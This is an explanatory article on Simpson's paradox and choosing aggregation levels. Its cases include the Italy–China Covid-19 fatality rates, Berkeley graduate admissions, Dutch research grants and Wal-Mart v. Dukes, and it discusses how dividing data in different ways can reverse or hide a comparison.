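These causal readings assume that nothing outside the diagram influences two of its three factors. Random assignment of the treatment, as in the imaginary drug trial, would be enough to identify the total effect but not the direct one. If an unrecorded illness raised a patient's blood pressure and also slowed recovery, comparing the two drugs among patients with the same later blood pressure would be misleading, even in a randomized trial.

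### A standardised rate depends on the mix

The reversal between Italy and China was short-lived. By 12 March, Italy's fatality rate had risen to 9.6% for people in their seventies and 17.0% for those aged 80 or over, both above China's. Part of Italy's early advantage may have been due to timing, since some patients counted as survivors in the first figures, from 9 March, had only just fallen ill.

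On 12 March, Italy still had lower rates among people under 70, apart from the tie among young children. The choice of age mix therefore determined which country had the lower standardised rate, as a calculation from the published counts shows.

| Age mix applied to both countries | Italy, 12 March | China, 17 February | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cases | 2.1% | 2.3% | Italy |
| Italy's cases on 12 March | 5.9% | 5.5% | China |

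The gaps are small, but the problem would be the same if they were large. An analyst could report either row as "adjusted for age". For the kidney stones, the choice of mix changed only the size of the gap, but when the direction of the gap differs between strata, the choice can change which group comes out ahead. A standardised comparison is therefore incomplete unless it states the mix used.

Subgroups should be weighted by their shares among the people the decision concerns. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of Spain deciding whether to copy China's approach or Italy's. Spain should weight the difference between the two countries at each age by the ages of its own patients, not those of patients in China or Italy.

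The ambiguity disappeared in later data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that the direct effect of changing from China to Italy, calculated with China's age mix, turned from negative to positive around mid-March. Reports at that time described northern Italy's health system as close to collapse, but the researchers say they can only speculate about the cause of the change. The total effect grew from 2.2 points to 11.4 by late May, while the indirect effect stayed between 3 and 3.5. The direct and indirect effects had opposite signs in 64 of the 132 ordered pairs formed from 11 countries and the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship. In those pairs, the difference in pooled rates could be a poor guide to which approach worked better.

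Neither the pooled figures nor the figures by age show how dangerous an infection was, because both cover only people who tested positive. Whether someone got a test depended on the country's testing policy and on how ill the person was, which depended on age. A positive test is therefore a collider, and both sets of figures condition on it. On the *Diamond Princess*, where health workers carried out 3,063 tests among 3,711 passengers and crew, 318 of the 619 people who tested positive had no symptoms. Only 7 of the 619 died, or 1.1%, although most were over 60. A country that tested only people with serious symptoms would have missed most mild cases and reported a higher fatality rate for the same disease.

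### Questions that are not about causes

Some questions can be answered without a causal diagram. If a health ministry asks what share of Italy's confirmed cases had died by 9 March, the answer is 4.4%. An undertaker or hospital planner may need that figure rather than a standardised rate, which would describe a hypothetical set of patients.

Predictions also follow different rules from decisions about treatment. Suppose someone draws a record at random from the 1986 study and reveals only that the patient had the keyhole operation. The best estimate of the chance of success is 83%, higher than the 78% for a patient known only to have had open surgery. If the person then reveals that the stone was small, or that it was large, the estimate is lower than for an open surgery patient with a stone of that size. These estimates are consistent because having the keyhole operation was itself evidence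 that the patient's stone was probably small.

For prediction, then, an analyst can use any factor known at the time, including mediators and colliders. The prediction holds only for cases that arise in the same way as those in the data. If the hospitals had started giving every patient the keyhole operation, its success rate would have moved towards 78%, because an analyst could no longer have inferred anything about the stone from the operation.

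Drug dosing is another case in which a pattern can be useful for prediction but misleading as a guide to action. Doctors often raise a dose until it has the effect they want, so patients who respond poorly end up on higher doses. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in such data higher doses can go with weaker effects, a pattern pharmacologists call the drug-titration paradox. A nurse who sees a high dose on a chart can reasonably expect a weak response, but would be wrong to conclude that lowering the dose would strengthen it.

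### The dispute over what makes a level right

In their 1981 article, *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick treated the choice of level as a question of how to predict the result for a new case. They argued that an analyst should use the rate for a set of recorded cases that the analyst regards as exchangeable with the new one. Roughly, this means that nothing known about the new case gives a reason to expect a different result. Lindley and Novick used the same numbers in two examples. They preferred the separate figures for patients divided by sex, but the pooled figures for plants of two varieties, divided by height, because the variety affects how tall a plant grows.

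The numbers in the plant and medical examples were identical, so the judgement about which level to use must have come from knowing that a plant's variety affects its height while a medical treatment does not affect a patient's sex. Exchangeability is useful because it requires the analyst to specify which new cases the figure is for. But when the question is what to plant or prescribe, judging exchangeability appears to need the same knowledge as drawing the arrows in a causal diagram.

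Pearl argues that reversals seem impossible because people read "patients who had this treatment recovered more often" as "this treatment makes recovery more likely". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he supports this in a 2014 article with two observations. A mere arithmetic error would not have fascinated scholars for a century or kept confusing people who had already had it explained to them. People's judgement about which table to trust also changes with the story attached to the numbers, as Simpson noticed.

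The causal sure-thing principle is a version of a rule from decision theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the coming election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win. Savage's rule is that he should buy without waiting for the result. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out in 1982 that this fails if the purchase helps the candidate the businessman dislikes. Jeffrey therefore limited the rule to cases where the act and the event are statistically independent.

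Pearl considers Jeffrey's limit stricter than necessary and requires only that the act not *influence* the event. In the kidney stone example, operation and stone size are strongly associated, so Jeffrey's version does not apply. Pearl's version still applies because the operation does not change how large the stone was beforehand. If open surgery really is better for small stones and for large ones, it must be better for the two together. In the blood-pressure example, the drug influences which row a patient ends up in, so Drug A can have the better direct effect at each level of blood pressure and still be the worse drug overall.

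In a 2011 article, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reject Pearl's explanation of why reversals surprise people. Their example of two bags of marbles produces a surprising reversal but involves no treatment or effect. They conclude that people are wrong about how ratios combine, and not necessarily about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that they do not identify the valid reasoning that people are misapplying. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also treat what to do about a reversal as a separate question from why it surprises people, and they offer no general answer to the first question.

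Pearl holds that the right answer may lie in the pooled data, the divided data or neither. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reply that either table can be right, even for the same data in the same context, depending on the question or on additional information. They also find no published example of the paradox in which neither table was right, and wonder whether this case is only a mathematical curiosity. The Covid-19 comparison looks like a counterexample if the question is how likely an infected person was to die, because testing distorts the rates at both levels.

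Spanos's test, which rejects pooled figures when subgroup averages differ, can lead to the wrong decision. In the blood-pressure example, recovery rates differ greatly between subgroups, so his test would count against the pooled comparison, even though that comparison correctly shows that drug B is the better choice.

The rest of the dispute has less effect on practice. A hospital manager can choose between operations without knowing whether reversals surprise people because they confuse causes with associations or because they are bad at averaging ratios. Pearl and his opponents can agree that his back-door calculation suits that decision, and that someone betting on the colour of a marble needs only the proportions in the box. Besides figures such as "83% against 78%", the manager needs the analyst to report which patients the figures are meant to apply to, whether the dividing factor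 came before or after the treatment, and what else might have influenced both the treatment and the result.

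## Berkeley admissions and other disputes over discrimination

One group can do worse than another in admissions, grants or pay because the people making the decisions treat its members worse, or because its members more often apply where most applicants fail. Pooled figures combine these two effects, while stratified figures are meant to isolate the effect of worse treatment, so the choice of aggregation level can determine who is blamed.

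### What the 1975 study found

The best-known case comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to begin graduate study in autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined whether an applicant's sex had influenced the decisions. They used "bias" to mean an association between sex and admission too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" to mean letting sex influence a decision when it was irrelevant to an applicant's qualifications.

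Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell began with Berkeley's pooled graduate admissions figures, which they already suspected were misleading. If men and women had had equal chances of admission, about 1,771 women would have been admitted. Only 1,494 were, a shortfall of 277, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was practically zero.

Each department's faculty largely decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues then looked for the departments responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85. Four of these had admitted significantly fewer women than expected at the 5% level, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. Even if no department had favoured either sex, about four of the 85 would have crossed the 5% threshold by chance.

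The apparent shortfall of 277 women among those admitted arose because men and women applied to different departments. Women made up almost two thirds of applicants to English but 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted more women tended to admit a smaller share of their applicants. The correlation between a department's admission rate and the male share of its applicants, weighted by the number of applicants, was 0.56.

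Bickel and colleagues calculated a single figure for the campus without merging the departments. They multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's admission rate for men and women combined, then added the results to get an expected total of 1,433 women admitted. The departments admitted 1,493, or 60 more, and a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The same calculation for the four previous years gave differences of +24, −4, +25 and +7 women, none of them significant. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women, and that in 1973 there was a small but significant bias in their favour.

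A campus total can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. Bickel and colleagues illustrated this with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". If the first admitted 50 too few women and the second 50 too many, their measure would show no bias. They therefore also checked individual departments over five years, and found two that had admitted notably fewer women than expected (16 fewer in one and 40 in the other) and two that had admitted notably fewer men. They suggested that one of the shortfalls of women was probably caused by a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men.

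### The six largest departments

The 1975 article does not print the counts for each department. The table most people know comes from a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* reproduces it. The table covers the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Higher rate |
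|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | Women |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | Women |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | Men |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | Women |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | Men |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | Women |
| **All six** | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | Men |

Some copies of the data on the web have different figures. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, for instance, lists 835 men in department A and an admission rate of 62% for men in department C. The figures above are consistent with the totals, since the six counts of men add up to 2,691 and the six rates give 45% overall. With 62% in department C, the overall rate for men would be about 48%.

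Men had the higher rate in departments C and E, so this example is not Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. The comparison does reverse when the rates for both sexes are weighted by the same mix of departments. Using the mix for all 4,526 applicants, the University of Pennsylvania page gives standardised rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

That four-point lead depends almost entirely on department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's but only 108 women applied. Without department A, both standardised rates are 33%. The six departments are therefore good evidence that the pooled gap arose because men and women applied to different departments, but weak evidence that departments generally preferred women.

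### The lawsuit that never happened

The blog post *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (The Refsmmat Report, 2016) points out that there was no lawsuit in the Berkeley case, although many retellings begin with someone suing the university for sex discrimination and end with statisticians defeating the claim. It quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Bickel said an associate dean "thought that the university might be sued". The post reports an unsuccessful search for the origin of the lawsuit story, which appears in many books and several scientific articles.

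The legend makes the department figures look more authoritative than they are, because it implies that a court accepted them as the right ones, when no court considered the question. The people who cleared Berkeley also worked there, and Hammel, who started the investigation, was an associate dean of the division that handled graduate admissions. Nothing suggests that this influenced the result, and they published the pooled figures alongside the department tests. But they knew that a large amount of research funding was at stake, and warned in a note to the article that federal agencies relying on the pooled table would have felt justified in withholding it.

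### What the department figures leave out

Sex influenced which department applicants chose, and department influenced their chance of admission, so department is a mediator, not a confounder like stone size. Comparing men and women within departments therefore excludes one way that being a woman could have lowered an applicant's chance of admission.

Comparing men and women within each department is the right way to test whether admissions committees treated women worse than men, because it removes the effect of women applying to more competitive departments. That effect should be kept when the question is whether women had a harder time getting into Berkeley, and the pooled gap of ten points includes it.

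Bickel and colleagues wrote that finding no bias in admissions did not rule out bias elsewhere in education. Schools had prepared fewer women than men in mathematics, and the departments that required more mathematics were easier to get into. Bickel and colleagues suggested that people without the mathematics applied to other fields, adding to the competition there. Students in the humanities and social sciences also took longer to finish, so those departments had fewer places to offer each year. In their summary, they described women as "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields with less funding and often poorer job prospects.

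This explanation puts the cause before the application, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls it a "pipeline problem". The textbook adds that the original analysis at best leads to further questions, such as why women avoided some departments and why the crowded departments stayed crowded. If women stopped applying to a department because it had a reputation for treating them badly, its admission figures could look perfectly fair. Universities and their funders have some say in how many students each field can take, so the indirect effect need not come entirely from the schools.

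*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) uses Berkeley to show that a conclusion about discrimination can depend on whether one counts an effect through a mediator as discrimination. The admission figures cannot settle that question. Someone who holds a university responsible only for how it judges applications will look at admission rates by department, but someone who also holds it responsible for how it divides places among departments will want the pooled gap as well.

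The size of the direct effect depends on whether it is averaged over the women or the men who applied. Pearl imagined an experiment in which every woman applied to the same department as before but wrote "male" on the form. At the six departments' admission rates, about 30% of the women would have been admitted, the same as the actual share. On average, the women therefore neither gained nor lost from how departments treated their sex, provided that the men and women who applied to each department were otherwise comparable. If the men had instead written "female", their share would have risen by about seven percentage points, mainly because so many of them applied to department A.

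### Hidden differences between applicants

The department figures have a serious weakness, because using them to judge bias requires assuming that men and women applying in the same field did not differ in ability, qualifications or promise. Bickel and colleagues stated this assumption and considered checking it against test scores and undergraduate grades, but thought the practical difficulties were enormous. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been unusually strong candidates. If so, their 20-point lead in admission rate would be compatible with fair treatment, or even with some bias against them.

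The statistician William Kruskal raised a more general version of this problem in an exchange with Bickel, published in 1977. A hidden factor may affect both where people apply and whether they get in, like the unrecorded illness in the blood-pressure example. Kruskal's example was the state an applicant lived in. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| Department 1 | Men admitted | Women admitted |
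|---|---|---|
| Living in the state | 80 of 100 (80%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Living elsewhere | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All applicants | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Suppose department 2 has the same figures as department 1 but with in-state and out-of-state applicants swapped, so that it prefers people from elsewhere. Each department then admits 60% of its men and 60% of its women. Across both departments, 200 men and 200 women live in the state and 200 of each live elsewhere, so sex and residence are unrelated. Yet in both departments, a woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place. The overall rates are equal because women apply more often than men to the department that prefers applicants from where they live. Since sex and residence both affect which department people apply to, department is a collider as well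 as a mediator.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount Kruskal's objection and observe that later work on Berkeley mostly ignored it. They tested whether the data from the six departments could have arisen without sex directly influencing admission, if a hidden factor could affect both the choice of department and the decision. Their test checks two inequalities for each department. If sex has no direct influence, the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, plus the share of all female applicants who applied there and were rejected, cannot exceed 100%. The same must hold with the sexes swapped.

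The Berkeley data pass the test, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these records. But the data would have passed whatever the committees had done. Department C drew the largest combined share of applicants, 12% of the men and 32% of the women, so its sum could not have exceeded 44% even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman. A critic could always attribute the result to some hidden difference between the men and women who chose the department.

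In practice nobody would accept that excuse for a department that rejected every woman, so "undecidable" here means unprovable without further assumptions. Records of the applicants' grades and test scores might help, but dividing the applicants into more departments would not.

### The dispute over Dutch research grants

A similar dispute arose in the Netherlands over Veni grants, which the national research council, NWO, awards to researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. NWO commissioned a study of its decisions, according to Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* (2015). In *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*, Van der Lee and Ellemers (2015) analysed 2,823 applications from 2010 to 2012. They found that NWO had funded 17.7% of the men and 14.9% of the women, and concluded that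 there was gender bias.

Grants went to 290 of 1,635 men and 177 of 1,188 women. This pooled gap was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.045. If one grant had gone to a woman instead of a man, the p-value would have been about 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In a letter to the same journal, the statistician Casper Albers argued that the pooled comparison was misleading because women applied more often in disciplines with low success rates (*Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*, 2015). Beate Volker and Wouter Steenbeek made a similar objection in another letter and added data from more years and from subject areas within the social sciences.

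In their *Reply to Albers*, Van der Lee and Ellemers conceded that correcting for discipline made the overall effect smaller and no longer significant. But they reported an interaction, meaning that the gap between men and women varied between the nine disciplines by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.025). Women did worse mainly in disciplines where many women applied and few people of either sex succeeded. Van der Lee and Ellemers argued that Simpson's paradox could not explain gaps within a discipline.

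Albers was right that the pooled gap did not show how reviewers treated men and women in the same discipline. He was less convincing in calling it Simpson's paradox, at least in the strict sense, because after the correction the gap shrank but did not reverse, and some disciplines favoured men while others favoured women. Teachers have nonetheless adopted the case as an example. *A Guide to Teaching Data Science* (2016) describes a class in which students divide the Dutch figures by research area and conclude that the case is another instance of the paradox.

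Van der Lee and Ellemers were right that a gap within one discipline cannot arise because men and women apply to different disciplines. However, a discipline is itself a group of subjects, and those within the social sciences have different success rates. If women applied more often in the subjects with lower success rates, a gap could appear in the social sciences even if every panel treated men and women alike. In their *Reply to Volker and Steenbeek*, they acknowledged that their data did not record these subject areas, so they could not rule out this explanation for a gap within a discipline.

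A gender gap that varies between disciplines may favour women in some of them, so the interaction does not establish a general bias against women either. Van der Lee and Ellemers also reported a significant "main effect" of gender in the model that included the interaction. The size and meaning of that effect depend on how the analyst codes or weights the disciplines, so it is not the same as an overall gap after correction.

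Another possible explanation is chance. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which uses the Dutch figures to test language models, finds no clear confounder and judges the differences between disciplines consistent with chance. Only medical sciences had a significant gap. With nine disciplines and no real differences, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5% level is about 37%. Chance fits poorly with the interaction test, which looked at all nine disciplines together, but that test's p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence for a claim of bias.

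Besides the difference in award rates, Van der Lee and Ellemers found that women received lower ratings than men for "quality of researcher" but similar ratings for the quality of their proposals. A difference in the mix of disciplines could also produce this pattern, but only if disciplines with more women gave lower scores to researchers and not to proposals. Van der Lee and Ellemers also found wording in the review materials that they thought favoured men. These findings do not depend on whether the pooled gap in awards remains after correction, but neither shows by itself that biased reviewing reduced the number of grants women received.

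As at Berkeley, correcting for discipline leaves open whether the funding system as a whole disadvantaged women. A study of several countries suggests that such a disadvantage may matter more than how panels treat men and women. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* includes data on over 135,000 applicants to government research funds in 2019, mostly in the European Union. In disciplines where 80% of researchers were men, men's success rate was about two percentage points higher than women's. These men's success rate was also about 11 points higher than that of researchers of either sex in disciplines where 80% were women. A funder that checked only for gaps within disciplines would miss most of the 11-point difference, although the data do not show whether it reflects prejudice against those fields, smaller budgets or something else.

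### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

A court had to deal with the level of aggregation in a case against Wal-Mart. Female employees claimed that the company discriminated against them in pay and promotion, and wanted to sue together. The Ninth Circuit's *Dukes v. Wal-Mart Stores* records that the proposed class included every woman employed at any of the company's American stores since 26 December 1998. That came to about 1.5 million women in some 3,400 stores. Wal-Mart left most decisions on pay and promotion to local managers.

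Richard Drogin, the statistician for the women, analysed the company region by region. For promotions, he compared the number of women who became managers with the share of women among the hourly workers available for promotion. He found significant gaps that he thought only discrimination could explain. Wal-Mart's expert analysed pay by store or smaller unit, and the company argued that there was no general pattern. Part of that disagreement comes from the size of the units, since a gap that is clear in a region may not be statistically significant in any one store.

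In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the claims of the women suing Wal-Mart did not have enough in common to proceed as a class action. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that regional or national gaps did not establish gaps at individual stores. A few stores might account for a regional difference in pay, in which case most of the women in that region would have no claim.

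He also thought the statistics would have been insufficient even if they had shown a gap in every store. One manager might say that few qualified women lived nearby, and another that promotions were based on performance. In his view, each decision would need separate examination unless a specific company practice linked them. The law firm Goodwin (2011) described the failure to identify such a practice as his more fundamental criticism.

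Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, disagreed. In a footnote to her dissent, she wrote that Drogin's regressions had shown gaps within stores, and that the majority's objection reflected "an arcane disagreement about statistical method" which the trial judge had already resolved. She argued that the company's policy of giving managers so much discretion itself raised a question common to all the women.

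The footnote matters because "regional" can describe two calculations. An analyst can merge all the workers in a region and compare men with women, which lets differences between stores affect the result. Or the analyst can compare men and women within each store and then average those gaps over the region, for example with a regression that has a separate term for each store. The second calculation, like the campus total for Berkeley, protects against differences in mix, so if Drogin's analysis was of this kind, the problem was not a reversal caused by merging the stores.

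Scalia's point that a few stores could account for the gap applies to both calculations. An average gap of 2% could mean a 2% gap in every store, or a 20% gap in a tenth of them and none in the rest. His arithmetic is sound, but it only shows that the gap may not have been uniform. A claim that Wal-Mart underpaid women on average would not have needed uniformity. The majority required it because the women wanted to sue as a single class.

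The Court therefore did not rule that store-level figures are the correct ones, or decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. The women remained free to bring individual claims or propose smaller classes. SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* reports that all nine justices agreed that the lower courts had used the wrong part of the rules for the back pay claims. The women later proposed three regional classes to the trial court, which rejected the proposal in August 2013.

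## How many ways there are to divide the data

The two sides in the Wal-Mart case argued over whether to analyze the data by region or by store, but an analyst with the personnel files could also have divided the employees by job, age, year of hiring or any combination of these. The more divisions an analyst can try, the more likely it is that one of them will produce the result the analyst wants.

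### How often random tables reverse

In 2009 the statisticians Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman estimated how often a reversal occurs in a random table with two treatments, two outcomes and two strata. They treated every way of dividing 100% among the table's eight cells as equally likely. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2×2×2 contingency tables* (2018) describes how to generate such a table by drawing eight numbers independently from the same exponential distribution and dividing each by their total. Pavlides and Perlman found a reversal in about 1 table in 60, and Nehmiz (2016), in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox*, notes that the figure is exactly 1/60 for this distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the estimate was also below 3% under another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which produces more tables with nearly empty cells.

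The Stanford Encyclopedia infers from the figure of 1 in 60 that reversals should be infrequent, while Xu (2014), in *An Analysis of the Mathematical Structure of Simpson's Paradox with Applications*, infers that nobody can ignore them. More relevant here, the Encyclopedia also questions whether the approach makes sense for real data that researchers can group in numerous ways. The figure applies to one table divided one way. If an analyst tried 40 independent divisions at those odds, the chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − (59/60)^40, or about 49%. Real divisions are not independent, however. Dividing patients by age and, separately, by whether they have retired produces nearly the same strata, so the second division adds little to the chance of finding a reversal.

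The random tables also have a wider pooled gap than the comparisons people argue about, averaging about 26 percentage points against less than 5 for the kidney stones, and a wide gap is harder to reverse. In *The Asymptotic Proportion of Subdivisions of a 2×2 Table*, Hadjicostas (1998) treated the pooled table as fixed, which is closer to the analyst's position, and asked what share of all the ways to split its counts produce a reversal. With two strata and many cases, the share depends only on the pooled odds ratio. Calculated numerically, it is about 1.2% for success rates of 60% and 40%, about 4% for the pooled kidney-stone figures, and close to 1 in 12 when the two rates are almost equal.

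Even if only 1.2% of divisions reverse a comparison, that can be a large number. If 60 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated patients recover, the counts can be split between two strata in about 6.3 million ways, and tens of thousands of these reverse the comparison. Most match no recorded fact about the patients, so the analyst's freedom depends on which divisions readers will accept as meaningful.

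### A division that reverses almost any comparison

If the labels may depend on the outcome, an analyst can always find a reversal. Here is one for the same 200 patients.

| | Treated | Untreated | Higher recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum 1 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | Untreated |
| Stratum 2 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | Untreated |
| All patients | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | Treated |

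An analyst can divide the patients into two strata so that the treated group has the lower recovery rate in both. Stratum 1 contains every treated patient who recovered, half the treated patients who did not, and half the untreated patients who recovered. Stratum 2 contains everyone else. In stratum 1, the treated group's recovery rate is below 100% and the untreated group's is 100%. In stratum 2, the treated group's rate is zero and the untreated group's is above zero.

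The same steps work for any comparison in which the leading group has at least two failures and the trailing group at least two successes, since each stratum needs one such failure and one such success. *Viewing Simpson's Paradox* uses algebra and geometry to reach the same conclusion, that infinitely many third variables would reverse an association unless it is extreme. The article argues that a reversal is therefore only as interesting as the real-world meaning of the variable behind it, which is for an expert in the subject to judge.

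No expert would accept the strata in the table, because the analyst had to know who recovered to assign them. Strata have to be defined by facts that precede the outcome, such as a patient's age on admission. That requirement is not sufficient, since a mediator such as blood pressure can also precede recovery. It also does little to constrain an analyst who chooses among the earlier facts after seeing the results. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no columns have over a million possible combinations of answers, so 200 patients would almost certainly all have different ones. A sufficiently complicated rule based on those columns could then reproduce the strata in the table without using recovery.

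### Cut-points and boundaries

An analyst who divides data by a continuous factor, such as age or stone size, has to choose the cutoffs. A variable with 100 distinct values can be split into two ranges in 99 ways and into three ranges in 4,851 ways. If the variable is age, all of these are divisions "by age", so a reader who accepts age as a sensible factor may not ask why the analyst chose those cutoffs.

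The early Covid-19 figures for Italy and China show how much the choice of age groups can matter. Splitting the data into ten-year age bands reversed the comparison between the two countries. The fatality rates below are calculated from the same published counts, merged into two age groups.

| Cut at age | Younger group, Italy | Younger group, China | Older group, Italy | Older group, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
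| 60 | 0.1% | 0.6% | **7.4%** | 6.0% |
| 70 | 0.9% | **1.3%** | 9.5% | **9.8%** |
| 80 | **2.4%** | 1.9% | 13.2% | **14.8%** |

If patients are split at age 70, China has the higher rate in both groups, so the reversal remains. If they are split at 60, Italy has the higher rate in the older group, because the Italians over 60 were older on average than the Chinese over 60. A split at 80 causes the same problem in the younger group. Broad age groups leave differences in age mix within each group, so a report that adjusts for age using only two groups may have adjusted for very little.

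An analyst can also divide the data by the outcome itself without making it obvious. Xu used data from a study of eight Dutch hospitals on whether giving patients antibiotics in advance prevented urinary tract infections. Xu divided the hospitals by whether more than 2.5% of their patients became infected.

| | Infected, antibiotics in advance | Infected, no antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with few infections | 20 of 1,113 (1.8%) | 5 of 720 (0.7%) |
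| Hospitals with many infections | 22 of 166 (13.3%) | 99 of 1,520 (6.5%) |
| All hospitals | 42 of 1,279 (3.3%) | 104 of 2,240 (4.6%) |

Overall, patients who had antibiotics were infected less often than those who didn't, but they were infected more often both in hospitals with low infection rates and in hospitals with high ones. Xu treats the hospital's infection rate as a confounder, perhaps reflecting hygiene or the doctors' skill, and concludes that patients were safer without the antibiotics.

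However, dividing hospitals by infection rate groups them by the outcome that the antibiotics were meant to prevent. The hospitals with rates below 2.5% gave antibiotics to 61% of their patients, and the others to 10%. If the drugs worked, they would have helped to put the first group below that line, and comparing patients within each group would hide that benefit. Doctors may also have given antibiotics to the patients most at risk, which would make the drugs look harmful both within each group and overall. Dividing the patients by hospital would at least have used a fact that preceded the infections. A ranking of eight hospitals can be cut in seven places, and the eight can be sorted into two groups in 127 ways.

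An analyst who divides data by area must choose how large to make the units and where to draw their edges. Geographers call the resulting uncertainty the modifiable areal unit problem. The chapter *Divide and Conquer* illustrates the effect of edges with North Carolina's 2012 congressional elections, in which Democratic candidates won about 51% of the vote but only 4 of the 13 seats. In a hypothetical case with equal turnout in every district, a party that gets 75% of the vote in four districts and 40% in the other nine has 50.8% of the total vote but loses nine seats. This is not Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, because the party is ahead in some districts and behind in others, but redrawing the lines can change how many districts it wins even if all the votes stay the same.

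### Cases that move between strata

A comparison over time can reverse because cases move across a fixed boundary. For example, grade inflation moved students into higher grade bands, which made average SAT scores fall within every band while the overall average rose.

Cancer survival can show the opposite pattern, which doctors call stage migration. Suppose a hospital classes 100 patients as early-stage, of whom 80 survive, and 100 as late-stage, of whom 30 survive. It then buys a better scanner, which finds small areas of spread that the old one missed. Among the next 200 patients, who are just as ill as the first 200, doctors class 80 as early-stage and 120 as late-stage. If 68 of the early-stage patients and 37 of the late-stage patients survive, survival has risen from 80% to 85% for early-stage cancer and from 30% to 31% for late-stage cancer, but overall survival has fallen from 55%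 to 52.5%.

The patients who changed category were worse off than a typical early-stage patient but better off than a typical late-stage one, so moving them raised both rates. The hospital could truthfully report better results at every stage while its overall results got worse. A division is useful for comparing two groups only if its labels mean the same thing in both. "Early-stage" meant something different after the scanner arrived, so the pooled figures are the right ones for judging the hospital here.

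Downey found survey data in which support for legal abortion, at least under some conditions, fell over time at every level of education but rose overall because more people had reached the higher levels. If education makes people more supportive, the overall rise is a real effect of more schooling. But the people who finish college when many do may differ from those who finished when few did, so the fall within each level may partly reflect a change in who is in it.

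### Adding one factor after another

An association that reverses when the data are split by one factor may reverse again when they are split further. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) considers data in which the direction of an association changes each time the analyst adds another factor.

The kidney-stone table reverses once when divided by stone size, and the recipe for constructing strata can reverse it again. The recipe splits the small stones into one stratum with 81 successes in 84 open operations against 117 in 117 keyhole operations, and another with 0 in 3 against 117 in 153. For large stones, the results are 192 in 227 against 27 in 27, and 0 in 36 against 28 in 53. The keyhole operation now has the higher success rate in all four strata, as it did in the pooled figures. These strata are absurd because they depend on the outcome, but the arithmetic would be the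 same if they corresponded to a real factor such as the surgeon's experience.

An analyst who adds real factors one at a time can stop at whichever step gives the preferred answer and describe the result as adjusted. Adding a factor doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to the truth, because the factor could be a mediator or a collider, but "we adjusted for stone size and surgeon" sounds even more careful than "we adjusted for stone size." The back-door criterion gives a reason to stop at a particular set of factors, provided that the analyst and the reader agree on the causal diagram.

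### Losing significance without a reversal

An analyst can make a difference seem to disappear, without reversing it, by dividing the data into groups too small to show it reliably. Suppose a company promotes 55% of its 2,000 men and 50% of its 2,000 women. The standard error of the gap is about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, well beyond the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the analyst divides the company into 20 units, each with 100 men and 100 women and the same underlying rates, the standard error within a unit is about 7.1 points, and a five-point gap is only about 0.7 standard errors from zero.

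Chance would make the observed gaps vary from unit to unit. Each unit would have only about an 11% chance of a significant result, so on average about two of the 20 units would have one. Women would have the higher promotion rate in about five of the 20. An analyst could then accurately write that 18 of the 20 units had no significant gap and that women did better in a quarter of them, although the underlying gap favoured men by the same five points in every unit. A unit would need about 1,560 men and as many women for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

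Averaging the 20 gaps reduces the standard error from 7.1 points back to 1.6 and returns z to 3.2, so the information is still in the data. Analysts lose it when they test each unit separately and treat "not significant" as "no difference".

An analyst who tests many units can also mislead in the other direction, by reporting only the units where chance alone produced a significant gap.

### Algorithms that search for reversals

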